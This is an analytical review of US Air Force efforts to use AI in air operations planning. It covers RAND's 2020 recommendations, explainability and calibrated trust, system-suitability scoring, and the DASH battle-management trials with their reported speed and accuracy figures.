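The team attributed much of the distrust to the difficulty of seeing how AI reaches its conclusions. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and methods for explaining its outputs worked mainly for images. The team therefore suggested using AI to make recommendations, with a decision-maker "in the loop for now". As explanations improved, the Air Force could gradually give algorithms control of more tasks and decisions.

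A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches an automated process and can interrupt it. The summary of the 2020 report puts decision-makers on the loop, which seems to conflict with the advice about trust. The two are compatible if people start in the loop and move onto it later, but the team did not say which decisions should move first or how good an explanation would have to be.

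The choice affects how much time AI could save. A mobile missile crew may fire and start to leave within minutes, and each approval uses some of that time. A person on the loop causes less delay but has to notice a mistake and stop the process before the weapon reaches its target.

It is also doubtful that better explanations justify giving software more control. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the rate at which people followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When it was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

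Explanations therefore improved the overall results without helping people catch the AI's mistakes. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad. The participants were not AOC staff, who have specialist training and may have other sources to check. But AOC staff may also have less time, and in a strike, accepting wrong advice could do much more harm than rejecting good advice.

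Language models make the problem harder, because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper recommends making users check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be mistaken. In an AOC, this would be easier when staff are planning tomorrow's flights than when they are attacking a moving missile launcher.

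CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion about military teams of people and machines. It found that defence research had focused on features such as transparency and explainability, which it considered necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argued that armed forces would also have to change their command structures, culture and training. They doubted that more human oversight would by itself prevent misuse.

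The exercises that Lingel and colleagues proposed could provide a more direct test. Staff could record each recommendation, whether they followed it and whether it was right, and the organisers could include some wrong recommendations to see who noticed. Over time, this would show how reliable the software was for each task and whether operators relied on it too much or too little. The test would also require the AOC to save its data.

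Testing the software alone would not be enough. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that armed forces should consider how well a model fits the team using it, as well as how reliable it is. There is still little evidence about this fit. The US Army has spent several years trying generative AI in planning events and command exercises, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes its true effect on human thinking and decision-making as "unexplored".

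## Comparing the advice with later studies and trials

Since 2020, RAND researchers have tested AI methods on small planning problems, and the Air Force has tried out planning software with its battle managers. The results help show whether the 2020 team's proposals would work. They are weaker evidence that anyone followed the team's advice, because the Air Force could have reached the same ideas on its own.

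### Matching an AI system to a problem

Lingel's 2020 team matched the tasks in its vignettes to broad kinds of AI, such as planners. Matthew Walsh and colleagues wanted to compare individual systems in a study that the Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned in 2019. Walsh and his coauthor Eric Hastings also worked on Lingel's study.

Researchers in a later study scored ten games or test environments and ten command and control (C2) processes from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics, including how fast operations move, how scarce data are, how much information is missing and how much is at stake. They used interviews with serving personnel for the C2 scores. The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics and the median C2 process had nine. Even StarCraft II scored zero for scarcity of data and for operational risk. The scores are judgements, but they support Lingel's caution about applying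 techniques from games to war.

The researchers also rated ten AI systems on eight capabilities, including robustness (whether a system gives reasonable results in unexpected conditions) and assuredness (whether an expert can establish that it works as intended). The six systems that did not learn averaged 3.3 out of 4 for assuredness, while the four that did all scored zero.

To connect problems with systems, the team invited 50 AI researchers to rate how important each capability was for each characteristic. The panel judged 36 of the 80 combinations extremely important, and robustness was extremely important for nine of the ten characteristics. A system's suitability for a problem is then:

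Suitability = Σ (pᵢ × cⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the problem's score on a characteristic, cⱼ is the system's score on a capability, and the sum runs over the 36 important combinations. For example, writing the master air attack plan scores 2 for tempo and a very fast program scores 4 for computational efficiency, so that combination adds 8 to the program's total.

The formula can give odd results. For chess, AlphaZero scores 33 and alpha-beta pruning, a much older search method, scores 85, although AlphaZero is the stronger player. Walsh and colleagues explained that the method is meant for real-world problems, where it matters whether people can understand and verify a system. But because the formula is a sum, a system can make up for a complete lack of one important capability by doing well on others.

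Walsh and colleagues found a mismatch between what the panel valued and what military research programmes measured. In their second volume, they reported that only 10 percent of the performance measures in 30 DARPA programmes concerned robustness, while 44 percent concerned whether a system's answers were valid. This is partly because developers usually show that a system works in a few cases before testing it across many conditions. A system could still pass most of these tests without anyone knowing how it would behave when the enemy did something new.

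The first volume also gives a rough idea of how much AOC work might need AI. Of more than 700 technical AOC requirements, 44 percent involved changing information, such as turning a commander's guidance into an attack plan. The rest involved storing information or passing it on, which ordinary software can often do.

### Testing the match on three problems

Walsh and colleagues applied their method to three case studies. The most informative covered the master air attack plan, which two shifts of planners normally take 24 hours to write. The test problem had 20 aircraft, four tankers, eight bases and 50 possible missions, each with a value.

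The team compared two methods, neither of which used machine learning. A "greedy" program scheduled the most valuable mission it could, then the next, until it ran out of aircraft or time. An optimiser searched for the combination of missions with the highest total value. The greedy program took two seconds to produce a plan within 17 percent of the best possible value. The optimiser took about ten minutes to find a better plan and ten hours to get within 2 percent.

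The optimiser lined up the start times of missions in the same area, so each tanker flight refuelled an average of 7.5 missions, compared with 2.6 in the greedy plan. A commander might wait for the optimiser's plan when preparing the next day's operations, but if a missile attack closed a runway, the greedy plan might be the only useful one because it took two seconds to produce.

Walsh and colleagues therefore suggested starting the optimiser from the greedy plan, so that staff would have a plan immediately and a better one later. This combination scored 200 for suitability, against 199 for the greedy program alone and 176 for the optimiser alone. The one-point difference hardly reflects what a commander would gain, so the scores are more useful for ruling out poor matches than for choosing between good ones. The test also assumed that every aircraft was available all day, which would be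 unlikely in the war that worried Lingel's team.

In the second case, a learning program had to position an airborne sensor in a modified version of StarCraft II and identify two moving ground units as friendly or hostile. With a perfect sensor, it nearly reached the maximum score after about 50 hours of training. With a sensor that was less accurate at longer distances, it had still not learned to observe both units after 200 hours. It succeeded once the team added a module that used known information about the sensor to recommend where to fly.

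That result qualifies the 2020 team's suggestion that simulations could train algorithms like those that play StarCraft. The learning program failed when the sensor had some noise, even with only two targets that followed fixed circular patrols. It may be more practical to build in what engineers already know about a sensor than to train a program to learn it.

The third case concerned a missing aircrew. A specialist estimated how each possible action would affect later events. Software then used the estimates to find the best strategies for both sides, assuming a perfectly rational enemy. The team scored the specialist and software together at 192 for suitability and a person alone at 138. These scores came from ratings, not from a trial in which planners worked with and without the software.

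Together, the case studies add a step that the vignettes lacked, which is running competing planners on the same problem. A vignette can show that staff need a planner, but developers need this comparison to see how much quality they would give up for speed.

### Later advice on intelligence analysis

In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Warren, Menthe and colleagues studied how the Air Force could combine information from different kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They identified the main difficulties in current analysis, assessed whether AI could help, and examined the risks of a hypothetical AI system. Two of the researchers, Mary Lee and Li Ang Zhang, had also worked on the 2020 report.

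They advised building high-quality datasets carefully and labelling them properly, which is more selective than "save everything". An organisation can follow both recommendations by keeping all its files and preparing only some of them for training.

Warren and colleagues also suggested a more practical way to achieve calibrated trust, which does not require the system to explain each answer. They argued that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its mistakes. For instance, an analyst who knows that a system was trained on few examples of vehicles in snow can check its winter results more carefully.

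Warren and colleagues disagreed more clearly with the 2020 team about where to begin. Lingel and colleagues had decided against starting from existing AOC processes. Warren and colleagues advised AOCs and intelligence units to favour tools that fit existing workflows, partly because staff were tired of new tools. They expected the Air Force to need more disruptive AI later, and thought modest early tools could prepare it for that change. Their approach is probably easier to carry out, but it could leave the Air Force with many small improvements to a process it needs to replace.

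They also warn in their report that analysts who rely on AI may lose the ability to do the work themselves, which would matter most if an attack cut off the software. Staff would still need to practise the tasks they had handed over to AI.

### The Air Force's model of battle decisions

The Air Force has developed its own way of identifying tasks for AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that companies were demonstrating software built on flawed or outdated ideas of battle management, and officials feared that this software would help commanders make bad decisions faster. A team on the Air Force Futures staff therefore rethought what battle management involves before looking for technical solutions.

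The result was the Transformational Model, which breaks battle management into separate decision functions. One function, deciding which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, applies whether the crew wants to attack a missile launcher, rescue a pilot or resupply a base. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible for the model, told DefenseScoop that it helps companies see what the Air Force lacks and write software quickly. The Air Force has shared the model with other services and allies.

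Like the vignette method, the model starts with the decisions people need to make instead of with a product. A vignette follows one mission from beginning to end, while the model isolates a decision that occurs in many missions. Isolating a decision makes software easier to test, but it can leave out delays between decisions, such as waiting for another command's approval.

### Trials with battle managers

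The Air Force tests software for these functions in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The sprints take place in Las Vegas at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the experimental centre that built OneChat. Lingel and colleagues had proposed using this centre to test algorithms with operators, but thought in 2020 that it had too little money to do what it aimed to do.

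The first trial, in April 2025, brought US and Canadian air battle managers together with four industry teams and one from the centre. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that the crews first managed a simulated battle without help, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. With the software, they took about one-seventh as long to decide, on average. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since they used the software second.

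For the second trial, in the summer of 2025, seven teams built tools to choose a weapon system for a target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, gave a smaller difference, ten options against three, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The two figures may measure different things.

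Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked, such as one that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. Henley reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent, but developers would need to confirm that on new problems.

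The third trial added British operators and a harder task, in which crews had to produce complete courses of action, such as plans for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft to other bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the most striking results of the series.

| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Crews with software took about one-seventh as long | Software made about as many errors as people |
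| DASH 2 | Match a weapon system to a target | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Similar accuracy, but some software plans were unworkable |
| DASH 3 | Produce a course of action | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | 97 percent workable for the best software, 48 percent for people |

The comparison between 97 and 48 percent is not quite fair, because it sets the best software against typical human performance. Henley also gives no figure for people and software working together, although the Air Force says it wants that arrangement. The article does not report how many plans the judges assessed or how they decided which were workable. The figures for all three trials come from Air Force officials, and Henley works in public affairs for the wing that includes the experimental centre.

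Weather remained a problem in the third trial because the simulation could not fully represent it. Organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand instead. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) from the AI. That is encouraging, but the trial did not test the software on the full range of weather that had caused errors a few months earlier.

One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. Nguyen described some of the tools' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. This account suggests that experience can reduce the distrust the 2020 team encountered, but it does not show whether crews also rejected the bad plans.

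The trials test several of the 2020 team's proposals, including software that recommends a play and software that finds suitable forces. They also put developers and operators in the same room, as the team had wanted. But the trials concern battle managers directing a fight minute by minute, not AOC staff preparing the next few days of operations. The site is unclassified, so companies and allies can take part easily, but the trials do not test moving information between secret networks. The published accounts of the first three trials do not describe any test with broken communications.

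The series has continued, and in September 2026 Henley (2026) reported on a two-week trial in which a member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The trial also tested a government-owned approach to acquiring C2 tools, according to Edwards (2026). The acquisition approach could matter as much as the software, since the 2020 team had found no clear route from the experimental centre to the AOC.

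### What happened to the recommendations

In 2020, Lingel and colleagues expected the Air Force to use the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract that Amazon had challenged after the Pentagon awarded it to Microsoft. They advised the Air Force to align its own investments with JEDI, and warned that JEDI might replace any local system bought in the meantime. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, before JEDI came into service. In December 2022 it awarded a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

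The Pentagon had wanted one supplier for JEDI partly because it thought linking several clouds would increase security risks. Once there were four suppliers instead, common data formats became more important. The team's advice to test data standards before moving to a cloud therefore stayed relevant after its advice about JEDI became obsolete.

The report also recommended that the Air Force Warfighting Integration Center lead JADC2 development and report to the service's chief of staff, and that the Chief Data Office set data policy for all operations centres. By 2025, however, the cross-functional team for the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's contribution to JADC2, was running the DASH trials. A separate acquisition office oversees the wider battle network, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*. The Air Force has created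 something like the central oversight the RAND team wanted, but has given it to different offices.

Central oversight had not produced a unified system by September 2025, when Major General Luke Cropsey, who headed that acquisition office, told The War Zone that a priority for 2026 was to reduce the many different systems to "some rational number". Earlier that year, the GAO had reported that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding CJADC2 investments and tracking progress.

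Returning to an AOC to see whether airmen have stopped retyping data would be a better test of success on data standards than looking for a written policy. An October 2018 memorandum had already required the whole Air Force to use a common C2 interface wherever possible, yet Lingel's team still found airmen retyping data in 2019.

People may be as much of an obstacle to adopting AI as systems are. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, concluded that the service's efforts to adopt AI had struggled to take hold within the institution. He recommended placing engineers inside units, giving leaders more power to act and keeping skilled staff.

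It is harder to show that the RAND report caused any of these changes. Henley's articles on the first three trials do not mention it. A 2022 National Academies review of the Advanced Battle Management System reached a conclusion about authority similar to RAND's. It found that the Pentagon's JADC2 team had too many participants and too little power, and called for a higher joint body to settle questions such as who commands operations across domains. But two groups studying the same organisation can notice the same problem independently. An order, budget request or programme plan that cited the RAND report as a reason for a decision would be stronger evidence of influence.

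### Whether faster planning would mean faster mistakes

The officials who developed the Transformational Model had raised the concern that AI may speed up bad decisions, which is perhaps the most serious objection to using it in command. The second DASH trial shows how this could happen even when a person has to approve every plan. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent only ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check those for one problem. People working alone had needed about 16 minutes to produce their own options.

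An officer under pressure would probably look at a few plans and approve one. The commander would then depend on the software to rank the right plans first, and on the officer to notice what it had missed. In Claude's example, the officer would need to remember that cloud can block an infrared sensor, the sort of detail planners might hope to leave to a computer.

The best reply is that nobody has to read all 300 plans, because software can discard those that break known rules about fuel, range or weather, then show the officer a few that differ in useful ways. Ohlund also argued that having several plans ready keeps options open as a battle changes. The first DASH trial still found a large time saving when it measured how long people and software took together, not just how quickly the software answered.

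That reply is convincing for errors that developers already know how to check for. It is weaker when the enemy does something new or the software lacks a vital piece of information. Future trials could test this by withholding such information from the software, giving it to the crew another way, and timing how long the crew takes to approve a plan that works.
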